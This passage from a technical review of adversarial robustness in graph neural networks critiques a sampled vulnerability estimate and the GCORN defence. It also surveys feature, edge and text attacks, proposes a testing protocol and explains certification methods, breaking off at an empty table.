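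The budget of 10 also allows different amounts of change per feature on different datasets, because the perturbation is spread over all of a node's features and the number of features varies. Besides Cora, the node-classification experiments used three other citation networks (CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv) and a computer science co-author network (CS).

| Dataset | Nodes | Features per node | Typical change per feature at ε = 10 |
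|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 1,433 | 0.26 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 3,703 | 0.16 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 500 | 0.45 |
| CS | 18,333 | 6,805 | 0.12 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 31,971 | 128 | 0.88 |

The change per feature is about seven times as large on OGBN-Arxiv as on CS, so a lower vulnerability on CS wouldn't show that CS is the safer application. Comparing two models on the same dataset is reasonable.

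For the earlier tightness check on Cora, Abbahaddou and colleagues used ε = 0.1, a hundredth of the budget they used to compare models. The total change in X is at most √n · ε in the Frobenius norm, so by the earlier layer-by-layer bound for that norm, the output on the rescaled axis moves by at most

‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ · ε/2

For a network whose weight norms multiply to 1, this limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, so the vulnerability is zero for every t of 0.05 or more, and no sampling is needed. At ε = 10 the limit is 5, which is above the maximum of the scale. Agreement between the bound and the estimate at ε = 0.1 is therefore not evidence that the bound is useful at the budget used for the comparisons.

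### Two errors in the sampler

The algorithm is meant to draw uniformly from all perturbations that move no node by more than ε. It doesn't quite do so.

The first error is in the radius. The volume of the perturbations that move no node by more than r is proportional to r^(nd), since each of the n nodes contributes a factor of r^d. The correct density for the longest perturbation is therefore

(nd/ε) · (r/ε)^(nd−1)

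The published density has d where it should have nd, so it is correct only for a single node. The proof sets n = 1 on the grounds that the longest perturbation among n nodes can have length r exactly when a single node's perturbation can. But the density depends on how much volume there is at each radius, not just on whether a perturbation of that length exists. For example, with two nodes and one feature each, the allowed perturbations form a square. The chance that both changes are below ε/2 in size is a quarter, but the published density gives a half.

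The second error is in the direction. Cutting an interval at random points gives uniform directions for the 1-norm, where the pieces are the sizes of the changes. The experiments used the Euclidean norm, where the pieces are the squares of the changes, so too few directions lie near the axes. With two features, 13% of the sampler's directions lie within 15 degrees of an axis, compared with a third of uniform directions.

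With many features, the radius error has little effect because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. On Cora, the published density gives an average longest perturbation of 9.993, while the correct density gives almost exactly 10. The perturbations at the other nodes are also about 0.07% too short on average.

The direction error usually becomes harmless too. Each feature's change has the correct variance, and the random signs keep the changes uncorrelated. An output that depends on many features sums many small contributions, so its change is close to normally distributed with or without the error. The exception is an output that depends mostly on one feature. A change of more than three times the typical size should then occur in about 0.3% of draws, but the sampler produces one in only about 0.01%.

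Neither justification holds for datasets with few features. In the standard version of PROTEINS, a collection of protein graphs that Abbahaddou and colleagues also used, each node has only three features. The sampler's longest perturbation averages 7.5 there instead of about 9.9, and the other nodes' perturbations average 5.6 instead of 7.5. On such datasets, the sampler tests a noticeably smaller budget than the reported one.

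Both errors are easy to fix. The nodes' perturbations are independent under the uniform distribution, so we don't need to draw the longest one first. For each node, we can draw d standard normal numbers, scale the vector to length 1, and multiply it by ε · u^(1/d), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. Abbahaddou's 2025 thesis keeps the original density and directions.

### How many draws are enough

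Abbahaddou and colleagues approach the number of draws as a problem of covering space. They ask how many draws it takes before a small ball of radius r, placed anywhere inside the budget, has at most a probability α of containing none of them. The answer is

N ≥ log α / log( 1 − (r/ε)^d )

For one node's features in Cora, with α = 0.05 and r/ε = 0.9, this comes to about 10⁶⁶ draws. For all 2,708 nodes, d becomes nd and the number of draws has about 178,000 digits. With 100 draws for one node, the condition holds only for balls with at least 99.75% of the full radius.

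Estimating a probability doesn't require samples from every part of the feature space, just as an opinion poll can estimate a party's share of the vote without interviewing somebody from every street. With N independent samples, the standard error of an estimated vulnerability v is √(v(1 − v)/N), which doesn't involve the number of features.

Guarantees that cover many inputs can also be independent of input dimension. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample inputs and run a robustness check around each one. The number of samples they need doesn't depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. The sample has to hit regions that carry substantial probability, which is much easier than hitting every small ball.

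With 100 draws from one graph, the standard error is 5 percentage points when the vulnerability is 50% and 3 points when it is 10%. If two models both have a vulnerability near 50% and the draws are independent, their estimates must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be clear. Using the same perturbations for both models would often reduce the noise in the comparison. If none of the 100 draws moves the output by more than τ, the vulnerability could still be up to 3% under the 3/N rule.

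A hundred draws are also almost useless for assessing vulnerability to an attacker. In the earlier Cora-sized example, they would have less than a 1% chance of revealing the flat boundary, and adding more draws would raise that chance only slowly.

### What the estimate measures on a single graph

Cora is a single citation network, so the average over graphs has one term. The estimate describes perturbations around that network's feature matrix and provides no evidence about how the model would behave on another network.

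The estimate also looks more precise on a single large graph than the standard error suggests. Abbahaddou and colleagues repeated their Cora estimate ten times for each of several sample sizes. The variance was almost constant from 40 draws onwards, and they concluded that a small number of draws is enough. That is probably right for this purpose, but the likely reason is that the output moves by nearly the same distance in every draw.

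To see why, suppose a linear network ignores the edges and maps each paper's 1,433 features to seven outputs through orthonormal weights. At ε = 10, the output matrix moves by about 14.5, or 0.14 on the rescaled axis. This distance combines 2,708 independent perturbations, so it varies by only about 1% from draw to draw. The vulnerability therefore falls from near 1 to near 0 as the threshold rises from 0.135 to 0.145. Including edges and activation functions would change these numbers, and dependence between neighbours would make the drop somewhat more gradual.

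In such a case, a curve of vulnerability against τ shows little more than how far the output typically moves, and it would be simpler to report that distance directly. Abbahaddou and colleagues plotted it for Cora and CiteSeer over a range of budgets. The output of an ordinary GCN moved much further than that of GCORN, their GCN variant that keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal.

Like γ, this distance depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose noise changes the difference between two logits from 2 to −2. The first class's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12, and the pair of probabilities moves by 1.08. If a second model has the same logits divided by 10, its first probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the pair moves by 0.14. Both models change their prediction, but at τ = 0.5 only the first counts as vulnerable. Since orthonormal weights restrict how fast logits can grow, lower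 confidence could explain part of GCORN's advantage on this measure.

### The estimates

GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability among the models that Abbahaddou and colleagues compared on four of the five node-classification datasets (Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv). They don't claim this for the fifth, CS, although GCORN had the highest accuracy there under every feature attack they tried.

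The mismatch is clearer in graph classification, where the model assigns one label to a whole graph. Here the average really does run over many graphs: 1,113 in PROTEINS, 1,178 in D&D (also proteins) and 4,110 in NCI1 (chemical compounds). Abbahaddou and colleagues report that GCORN and two baselines had nearly identical vulnerabilities on all three datasets. These are the accuracies of an ordinary GCN and of GCORN, with the GCN's first in each cell:

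| Dataset | No attack | Gaussian noise | PGD | GCORN's lead under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.4% / 74.1% | 66.7% / 71.7% | 56.7% / 65.4% | 8.7 points |
| D&D | 75.8% / 76.4% | 70.9% / 75.1% | 61.8% / 68.6% | 6.8 points |
| NCI1 | 75.7% / 74.8% | 67.1% / 71.8% | 54.9% / 62.4% | 7.5 points |

Even a tenth of the PROTEINS graphs would provide about 11,000 draws, for a standard error below half a percentage point, so too few draws can't be the explanation. The accuracies are less certain, especially on D&D, where their standard deviations under PGD are above 4 points, but the lead is similar on all three datasets.

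GCORN also leads by 4 to 5 points in the Gaussian noise column, where the perturbations are random, so the vulnerability estimate did not capture a difference in average-case behaviour either. The difference between average-case and worst-case robustness therefore explains only part of what the estimate missed.

The scaling of the output distance may be responsible. Dividing by 2√n makes sense when the output has a row for each of n nodes, but a graph classifier returns a single row, which can move by at most √2. If the experiments applied the same scaling here, as their description implies, the largest possible distance for a graph of average size is 0.11 on PROTEINS, 0.04 on D&D and 0.13 on NCI1. If the threshold is above these values, a graph of average size counts as safe for every model, however much the noise changes the prediction.

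The budget is another possible cause. In the standard versions of these datasets, each node's features are all zeros except for a single 1 that marks its type. A perturbation of length close to 10 would swamp that signal, so models that differ under smaller perturbations might all behave similarly.

Counting changed labels under the same random perturbations would avoid the problems with scaling and confidence. For node classification, the natural measure is the share of nodes whose label changes, averaged over draws, and for graph classification it is the share of graphs. Neither needs a threshold τ, but both would still depend on the budget, and neither would measure what an attacker could do within it.

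## Training a graph network with orthonormal weights and testing it under attack

The bound on expected vulnerability contains the product of the weight matrices' norms, which training can control. Abbahaddou and colleagues control the norms with GCORN (Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network), a GCN that replaces each weight matrix with a nearly orthonormal one every time it runs. GCORN kept more of its accuracy under feature attacks than an ordinary GCN did, but the attacks may have been much weaker than the worst possible ones.

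### Björck and Bowie's iteration

If every layer has orthonormal weights, the product of the spectral norms is 1. Ordinary training would soon undo this, because each gradient step changes the weights. GCORN therefore trains an unconstrained matrix W, but in each forward pass it computes a nearby orthonormal matrix Ŵ and uses that in the layer. It finds Ŵ with an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. The first-order version starts from Ŵ₀ = W and repeats

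Ŵₖ₊₁ = Ŵₖ · ( I + ½ · (I − ŴₖᵀŴₖ) )

If Ŵₖ is already orthonormal, ŴₖᵀŴₖ equals I and the update changes nothing. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions, and the largest is its spectral norm. Each update keeps these directions the same and replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2.

Take a 2 × 2 matrix with 1.2 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

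| Updates | First diagonal entry | Second diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The matrix approaches the identity, which is the orthonormal matrix closest to it.

The iteration converges if the spectral norm of WᵀW − I is below 1, meaning every singular value of W lies between 0 and √2. Far outside this range, it can diverge. A singular value of 3, for example, becomes −9 and then 351. Abbahaddou and colleagues prevent this by first rescaling W according to its spectral norm. Dividing W by that norm makes every singular value at most 1 and leaves the nearest orthonormal matrix unchanged.

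This rescaling brings the spectral norm to 1, so it lowers the bound as much as full orthonormality would. The iteration then raises the smaller singular values, so the layer passes on all directions with similar strength. That should help accuracy, but it doesn't lower the bound any further. Testing a GCN with rescaled weights and no iteration would show which step produces the robustness, but the published comparisons don't include this test.

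The bound also holds if the iteration stops early. After three updates, a singular value that started at 0.1 has only reached 0.33, but no singular value has risen above 1.

On OGBN-Arxiv, the first layer maps 128 features to 512 hidden units, and 512 columns of length 128 can't all be perpendicular. The iteration therefore makes the rows orthonormal, which also gives a spectral norm of 1. The bound still includes the walk sums and the norms of any unconstrained weights after the GCN layers as factors.

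### Cost and the contrast with Parseval regularisation

Higher-order versions of the iteration add terms such as ⅜(I − ŴₖᵀŴₖ)² inside the bracket. Each update then gets closer to an orthonormal matrix but takes longer. On Cora, with the number of updates fixed, Abbahaddou and colleagues found:

| | GCN | GCORN, order 1 | GCORN, order 2 | GCORN, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.8 s | 4.8 s | 8.7 s | 10.9 s |
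| Clean accuracy | 79.2% | 78.8% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under random noise | 68.4% | 77.1% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

They chose order 1 for the other experiments. The gains from higher orders are small next to the variation between runs.

How long the iteration takes depends on the size of the weight matrices, not the size of the graph. On OGBN-Arxiv, GCORN took 78.4 seconds to train and the GCN took 77.8. The gap was larger on CS, at 15.5 seconds against 6.1, probably because CS has 6,805 features per node and therefore a large first weight matrix. By comparison, the running time of GNN-SVD, a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix, grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

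Parseval regularisation, an older method from image classification, also pushes weights towards orthonormality, but with a penalty during training. Wu and Yu's regulariser contains a similar term. Penalising the weights is closely related to Björck orthonormalisation, because a gradient step of size ½ on the penalty ¼‖WᵀW − I‖² (in the Frobenius norm) is exactly one first-order Björck update.

With a penalty, however, training combines this step with the gradient of the classification loss, so the weights end up at a compromise between the two that depends on the penalty's strength. GCORN instead runs several full updates inside the network and computes the classification loss with the resulting weights. Every update is differentiable, so gradients flow back through the iteration to W. Abbahaddou and colleagues say that such penalties can also reduce accuracy and are hard to tune on large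 datasets.

### Accuracy under feature attacks

The main experiments used five node-classification datasets and ten training runs per model. All models had two message-passing layers and the same training settings, with 16 hidden units per layer, or 512 for OGBN-Arxiv. There were three kinds of attack:

- Random noise adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ψ to every feature, with ψ = 0.5 or 1.
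- PGD has a "perturbation rate" of 15%.
- Nettack, a poisoning attack, tries to change the predictions for 40 chosen nodes. Ten of these had the largest classification margins, ten had the smallest, and the rest were random.

Each cell gives the accuracy of an ordinary GCN, a GCN with Parseval regularisation, and GCORN, in that order.

| Dataset | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Noise, ψ = 1 | PGD | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
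| Cora | 68.4 / 72.9 / 77.1 | 41.7 / 55.3 / 57.6 | 54.1 / 68.6 / 71.1 | 60.9 / 67.5 / 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | 57.8 / 65.1 / 67.8 | 38.2 / 51.2 / 57.3 | 52.3 / 62.1 / 65.6 | 55.8 / 69.2 / 77.5 |
| PubMed | 68.3 / 71.8 / 73.1 | 60.1 / 61.3 / 65.8 | 66.1 / 68.9 / 72.3 | 60.0 / 68.3 / 70.8 |
| CS | 85.3 / 87.6 / 89.8 | 69.9 / 78.7 / 81.3 | 71.3 / 77.3 / 79.6 | 55.8 / 75.8 / 78.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 68.2 / 68.3 / 69.1 | 66.4 / 66.1 / 67.3 | 67.5 / 67.6 / 68.1 | 49.2 / 55.8 / 55.8 |

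The experiments also included three other defences: GCN-k, which adds a measure of feature similarity to the message passing; RGCN, which represents hidden values as Gaussian distributions; and AirGNN, which adapts how strongly each node mixes with its neighbours. GCORN had the highest accuracy in all 15 noise and PGD comparisons. On Cora, where clean accuracy was almost equal, PGD lowered accuracy by 25 points for the GCN and 8 for GCORN.

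Averaged over the five datasets, Parseval regularisation provides 61% of GCORN's improvement over the GCN at ψ = 0.5, 68% at ψ = 1 and 73% under PGD. This supports the idea that restraining the weights improves robustness. GCORN's own contribution, the iteration inside the network, adds about two to three points beyond that.

The Nettack results are less precise. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/120, as we'd expect from three runs with 40 target nodes each. GCORN's lead over Parseval regularisation on Cora would then be one node. RGCN beat GCORN on PubMed and AirGNN beat it on OGBN-Arxiv, also by about one node each.

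Abbahaddou and colleagues applied the same idea to the graph isomorphism network (GIN). Accuracy under PGD rose from 61.4% to 69.5% on Cora and from 44.1% to 58.3% on CiteSeer. The undefended GIN also withstood the stronger noise better than the GCN, with 54.5% accuracy on Cora against 41.7%. The GIN has a larger bound because its walk sums are much larger, so a larger bound doesn't necessarily mean a more fragile model.

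### How large the attacks were

At ψ = 1, random noise does more damage to the GCN than PGD does on all five datasets. That can't happen if both have the same budget and PGD works properly, because a search could start from the random perturbation and keep it if it found nothing more damaging. So either PGD had a much smaller budget or it searched poorly.

With d features per node, the noise has a length close to ψ√d.

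| Dataset | Noise length per node, ψ = 0.5 | Noise length per node, ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.9 | 37.9 |
| CiteSeer | 30.4 | 60.9 |
| PubMed | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| CS | 41.2 | 82.5 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 5.7 | 11.3 |

At the same ψ, the perturbation is therefore seven times as long on CS as on OGBN-Arxiv. Most of these lengths also exceed the budget of 10 used in the sampled estimates of vulnerability. Abbahaddou and colleagues normalised the features but don't give the resulting scale. If each feature vector had length 1, the noise on Cora at ψ = 1 would be 38 times as long as the vector.

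The PGD budget is less clear, because "15%" is given without a norm. If each feature can move by up to 0.15, a perturbation on Cora has a length of at most 5.7, less than a sixth of the length of the noise at ψ = 1. The smaller length could explain why PGD did less damage, but a well-aimed attack of length 5.7 should usually do more harm than the noise. By the √d law, a perturbation of length 1 in the most harmful direction can match noise of length 37.9.

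Another experiment changed 10% of the edges and added noise at ψ = 5. The GCN classified 76.7% of Cora nodes correctly and GCORN 79.8%, compared with 41.7% and 57.6% under noise alone at ψ = 1. Adding an edge attack and using five times as much noise shouldn't improve accuracy, so ψ or the features must have had a different scale in the two experiments.

None of this changes the ranking of models within a column, provided every model faced the same perturbations. But we can't compare the noise columns with the PGD column to measure the gap between the average case and the worst case, and we can't read the PGD column as robust accuracy for a known budget.

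### Attacks on the edges

GCORN is designed to resist feature attacks, but Abbahaddou and colleagues also tested it against three attacks that change up to 10% of the edges. The first, Mettack, is a poisoning attack that takes gradients through the training process. The second is a version of PGD that searches over edges. The third, DICE, removes edges between nodes of the same class and adds edges between nodes of different classes. GCORN had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons across four citation networks.

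Three of the four exceptions were on PubMed. Under Mettack, GCORN reached 71.8% there, while GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, reached 84.8%. The fourth was DICE on Cora, where Parseval regularisation led by less than a percentage point.

The small weight norms probably help here too, because the bound for edge attacks contains the same product. But later attacks broke or weakened four of the rival defences (Jaccard-GCN, GNN-SVD, RGCN and GNNGuard), so their scores are a doubtful basis for comparison.

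### Whether any attack was adaptive

An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence. The noise attack isn't adaptive, because it doesn't use the model. Nettack usually isn't adaptive either, because it searches for changes that harm a simplified GCN.

It is unclear only for PGD whether the attack used the gradients of each defended model. Abbahaddou and colleagues call it a white-box attack, which suggests that it did, but they don't say so explicitly. Many defence papers instead compute the attack on an ordinary GCN and then transfer the perturbed graph. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), found this practice so common that papers often don't mention it. When a paper says only that it uses PGD, they assume the attack was transferred.

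An adaptive attack on GCORN would be easy to build. After training, GCORN is a GCN with fixed, nearly orthonormal weights, and every step is differentiable, so an attacker can compute each Ŵ once and run ordinary PGD on the result. GCORN's advantage may well survive such an attack, because certified accuracies on Cora, which don't depend on any particular attack, also favour it, but how large the advantage would be under a strong attack is unknown.

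### What adaptive attacks did to other graph defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by strategy and chose seven, mostly the best-known of each kind, before running any experiments. They designed attacks on the graph's edges for each defence. To give each defence a fair test, they first tuned its settings for robustness without reducing clean accuracy.

For each budget, they kept the strongest attack they had found and plotted accuracy against the budget. Their summary score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. A score of 0 means the model does no better than that network, and 1 is a perfect score. The table gives scores on Cora ML, a variant of Cora, for attacks on already trained models.

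| Model | Attack designed for an ordinary GCN | Attack designed for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN (the same defence as GNN-SVD) | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |

With transferred attacks, all seven defences look better than the undefended GCN. With attacks designed for each model, only Soft-Median-GDC remains clearly better than it, and GNNGuard falls from second place to below the GCN. Across all settings tested, adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average.

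SVD-GCN shows how such an attack is developed. It replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the matrix's broad pattern and filters out most of the edges that Nettack adds. The approximation also makes gradients unstable, so a direct gradient attack works badly. Mujkanovic and colleagues observed that the filter lets through changes in a few dominant directions. For the attack only, they replaced the filter with weights that measured how much of each possible edge would get through. Changing 5% of the edges then reduced accuracy on Cora ML to 9%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features.

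Such tricks may not be necessary for GCORN, since it has no filter or unstable component. The seven defences were also mainly aimed at structural attacks, so we can't infer from their failures that GCORN will fail against feature attacks. But those failures show that a defence's lead over a GCN under a transferred attack can disappear.

Graph transformers, a newer architecture, have the same problem. They let every node exchange information with every other node, and many represent the graph's structure with discrete quantities such as shortest-path lengths, which have no gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) built continuous substitutes for these quantities. One model, Graphormer, learns a separate vector for each number of neighbours. Fractional numbers of neighbours arise only during the attack's continuous search, and for a node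 with 2.3 neighbours the substitute combines 70% of the vector for 2 with 30% of the vector for 3. On discrete graphs, the substitute gives the same output as the original model.

The tests covered five graph transformers. When the task was to detect fake news from the way it spreads, an attack that added users from other graphs could halve a model's accuracy by changing 2% of the edges. On Reddit discussion threads, the gradient attack brought most models' accuracy close to zero at large budgets, while a random search with as many model evaluations never worked well. But for one transformer, SAN, an attack transferred from a GCN was stronger than the adaptive one. Because adaptive attacks can also fail, a careful test runs several attacks and keeps the strongest result.

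Foth and colleagues also trained models on their own attacks. This made Graphormer, one of the most fragile models, much more robust than a GCN trained in the same way. These experiments also concerned edges and added nodes, so they do not show how transformers respond to changes in existing features.

### Other defences against feature attacks

GCORN has to control the weights throughout training. Some alternatives require less control. NoisyGCN, for example, adds random noise during training, which takes little compute and works with many architectures. But when image classifiers were trained with noise, they became more robust to random perturbations and gained almost no robustness to attacks.

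Abbahaddou describes a second alternative, RobustCRF, which corrects a trained network's predictions during use, without changing the network itself. It uses a conditional random field, a probabilistic model that adjusts several related predictions together, to make the prediction for an input agree with those for similar graphs.

We expect the correction step to work best when an attack lands in a small region of misclassified inputs, because the network still classifies most neighbouring inputs correctly. If the attack pushes the input well past a flat decision boundary, the neighbours are misclassified too, and the correction step keeps the error. An adaptive attacker would aim for the second case, so a fair test has to attack the network and the correction step together.

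The starting weights also matter for an ordinary GCN. The spectral norm of a weight matrix after training is at most its initial norm plus the total size of the updates. Smaller initial weights and fewer training steps therefore lower this upper limit, but not necessarily the norm itself, and fitting the data may require large weights. GCORN's rescaling removes the effect of the initial scale, though the initial directions can still influence the result. A fair comparison would tune the GCN's initialisation and training time as carefully as GCORN's number of iterations.

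### When the features are text

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, tested attacks that edit the text itself, which a language model then converts into features. They used ten datasets, including citation networks, social networks and online shops, and the defences they tested included GCORN and NoisyGCN.

In the main attack, the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts of 40% of the test nodes. Its instructions were to write text of similar length that did not belong to the node's class or, where possible, to its neighbours' classes. The budget limits how many nodes change but not how much each text changes. To apply the bound on expected vulnerability, we'd first have to measure how far the rewritten texts move the features.

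Ordinary GCNs did comparatively well against this attack, while several defences that had resisted changes to the edges did badly. One of these, GNNGuard, gives more weight to links between similar nodes, so when an attacker rewrites a node's text, it may cut the node off from neighbours that could have corrected the error. Lei and colleagues found this trade-off across many models. Most were robust to either text changes or edge changes, but rarely to both.

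The attack may favour networks that rely on neighbours. If somebody replaces a paper on databases with a text on robotics, a classifier that labels it "robotics" has classified the new text correctly, but this counts as an error in the test. The original label may still be right for a forged profile in a social network, but this is less clear for a paper.

A second attack, TextFooler, avoids most of this difficulty because it swaps individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. Lei and colleagues used it against a GCN whose features came from a small language model called MiniLM. They then tested the altered texts on models with three different kinds of features. These are the accuracies on Cora:

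| Model | MiniLM features | Bag of words | RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 57.3% | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| NoisyGCN | 59.4% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| RGCN | 76.3% | 86.6% | 87.0% |
| GRAND | 60.0% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GNNGuard | 49.6% | 80.4% | 71.4% |

The attack works when the tested model uses the same features as the model the attack was designed for. Otherwise it does far less damage, and a tester might conclude that an undefended GCN is robust. In the first column, noise injection gains only two points over the GCN, while RGCN gains 19. The attacker here targeted a GCN, so RGCN's lead could shrink under an attack designed for RGCN.

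Lei and colleagues also propose a defence for such graphs, SFT-auto, which trains a large language model to recognise altered texts as an extra class, then classifies nodes with such texts from their neighbours alone. In the training examples of altered texts, each node has text from a node of another class. This resembles the rewriting attack in the main test, so subtler edits would be a harder test of the detector.

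### A protocol for testing defences against feature attacks

A test that avoids the problems above could proceed as follows.

1. **State the budget as a length per node.** Report it relative to the typical length of a feature vector, and say how many nodes the attacker may change. Use the same lengths for random noise and for attacks. On Cora, noise of length 1 corresponds to ψ = 0.026.

2. **Attack the defended model itself.** Take gradients through every component, and replace any that block or distort them with a smooth substitute during the search. Always measure the final accuracy on the intact defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend a loss based on the gap between the true class and its nearest rival, because the usual training loss can grow without any more predictions failing.

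3. **Add other attacks and keep the strongest result at each budget.** Include several random starts, perturbations transferred from other models and a search that needs no gradients.

4. **Check that the attack works.** At equal length it should do at least as much damage as random noise. More steps shouldn't make it weaker, and a very large budget should bring accuracy close to zero unless the graph alone is enough to classify the nodes.

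5. **Plot accuracy against the budget, starting from zero.** Show one curve for noise and one for the strongest attack. An area under the curve can supplement the plot but, like an average margin, it can hide the budgets at which one model overtakes another.

6. **Include the right baselines.** These are a well-tuned GCN, a GCN with rescaled weights but no Björck iteration, and a method that ignores features altogether, such as spreading the known labels along the edges. Where a defence drops below the last of these, throwing the features away would be the better defence.

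7. **Test edited text separately if the features come from text.** Use the same text encoder for the attack as for the model under test, and have people check on a sample that the original labels still apply.

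## Certifying graph predictions against the worst feature attack

If a node's logit gap satisfies the Lipschitz condition, no feature attack within the budget can change the node's prediction, but the condition works poorly for word features. Adding one word to a bag of words moves a paper's features by a Euclidean distance of 1. If the weight norms and the walk sum are all 1, certifying a prediction requires a logit gap above 1.41 for a budget of one word per paper and above 4.47 for ten words per paper.

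Other certificates instead measure the size of an attack by the number of features or nodes changed. Most cover attacks at test time. Attacks on the training data need a different kind of proof.

### Relaxing the network

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificates for graph networks under attacks on node features. The attacker can flip at most Q binary features in total, and at most q at any one node. For each target node, the goal is to find the smallest value that the attacker can force for the predicted class's logit minus a rival class's logit. If this difference is positive for every rival, no allowed attack changes the predicted label.

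Finding the exact minimum margin is too hard because there are too many combinations of features and ReLU makes the problem non-convex. Zügner and Günnemann relax the problem by also allowing some feature and network values that can't actually occur. The minimum over this larger set can't be higher than the true minimum, so if it is positive, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

For each hidden unit, the method first computes a lower bound R and an upper bound S on the inputs that the attacker could cause. If R and S have the same sign, ReLU is a straight line over that range and needs no relaxation. Otherwise, the relaxed unit can return any value between ReLU and the straight line that joins its values at R and S. If R = −1 and S = 3, for example, that line is ¾(x + 1). ReLU returns 0 for an input of 0, but the relaxed unit can return anything from 0 to 0.75.

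The relaxed features can take any value between 0 and 1, as long as the changes stay within Q and q. Zügner and Günnemann prove that at least one of the worst relaxed attacks sets every feature to exactly 0 or 1, so relaxing the features doesn't weaken the certificate.

The relaxed problem is a linear program. It does not have to be solved in full for every node, because any allowed solution to its dual, a companion problem, gives a valid lower bound on the gap. A simple default solution to the dual takes about as much computation as running the network once per class. On Cora-ML, using this default lowered the average number of certifiable changes by only 0.54.

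The dual solution also suggests which features to attack. If changing them flips the predicted label in the original network, the node is provably not robust. For ordinarily trained GCNs at Q = 12, the method proved 54% of Cora-ML nodes robust and about a quarter not robust. On CiteSeer, it proved 17% robust and about two thirds not robust. It could not decide the remaining nodes in either dataset.

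The lower bound is differentiable, so it can also guide training. Zügner and Günnemann add a penalty for each rival class:

max(0, M − lower bound on the gap)

For labelled nodes, the margin M is log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. For unlabelled nodes, training uses the predicted class and a smaller M of about 0.4, because the prediction may be wrong and a large margin would make the network more confident in the error. The objective also keeps the usual loss on the unrelaxed network, which protects accuracy.

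| Dataset | Certified at Q = 12, ordinary training | Certified at Q = 12, robust training | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 17% | 76% | 67% / 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% / 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% / 86% |

A certified prediction can still be wrong. On Cora-ML, with 10% of the nodes labeled during training, the robust network's accuracy over all nodes was about 85%. It certified its predictions for 91% of nodes, so at least 6% of nodes had a prediction that was certified but wrong. Its certified accuracy, the share of nodes that are both correct and certified, was therefore between 76% and 85%.

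The budget is also small for an attacker who can edit many papers, because changing one word in each of 13 nearby papers exceeds Q = 12. The per-node limit q was 1% of the features, or about 29 words on Cora-ML, so the attacker could make all 12 changes in one paper.

*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) instead uses polyhedra abstract interpretation, which uses linear inequalities to track the set of possible values through the network. It also derives collective robustness for the whole graph. Separate certificates allow a different perturbation for each node, but a real attacker must choose one altered graph. Counting the nodes whose predictions an attacker could change one at a time can therefore overstate the damage from a single attack.

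### Smoothing with separate budgets for added and deleted features

The relaxation depends on the internal structure of a GCN. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy inputs, so it works with any graph network. But Gaussian noise, which gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), doesn't suit binary features. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) instead delete each present feature with probability p₋ and add each absent one with probability p₊.

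The probabilities of adding a word (p₊) and deleting one (p₋) need to differ because most features are absent. Cora-ML has 2,879 possible words, so even p₊ = 0.01 adds nearly 29 random words to each paper. Deletion affects only the words a paper already has, so p₋ can be much higher.

The certificate has one radius for added features, r_a, and another for deleted features, r_d. It guarantees that the smoothed prediction for a given node stays the same under any attack that adds at most r_a features and deletes at most r_d, anywhere in the graph.

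Suppose p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, and 90% of noisy copies give a paper the label "databases". An attacker deletes three words from the paper or its neighbours. We can check whether the label is safe as follows:

1. In noisy copies of the original graph, all three words are missing with probability 0.6³ = 0.216.
2. In noisy copies of the attacked graph, they are all missing with probability 0.99³ = 0.970, since the noise rarely adds a word back.
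3. In the worst case, the 10% of original copies with another label all lack the three words. They then make up 0.1/0.216, or 46%, of the copies that lack them.
4. This 46% also applies after the attack, because copies that lack all three words have the same distribution for both graphs. The attack can therefore raise the share of other labels to at most 0.970 × 46%, or 45%.

"Databases" keeps at least 55% of the votes, so the certificate holds. With four deletions, other labels could get 74%, so there is no certificate. The same method gives these limits for other vote shares:

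| Votes for the label | Additions certified, with no deletions | Deletions certified, with no additions |
|---|---|---|
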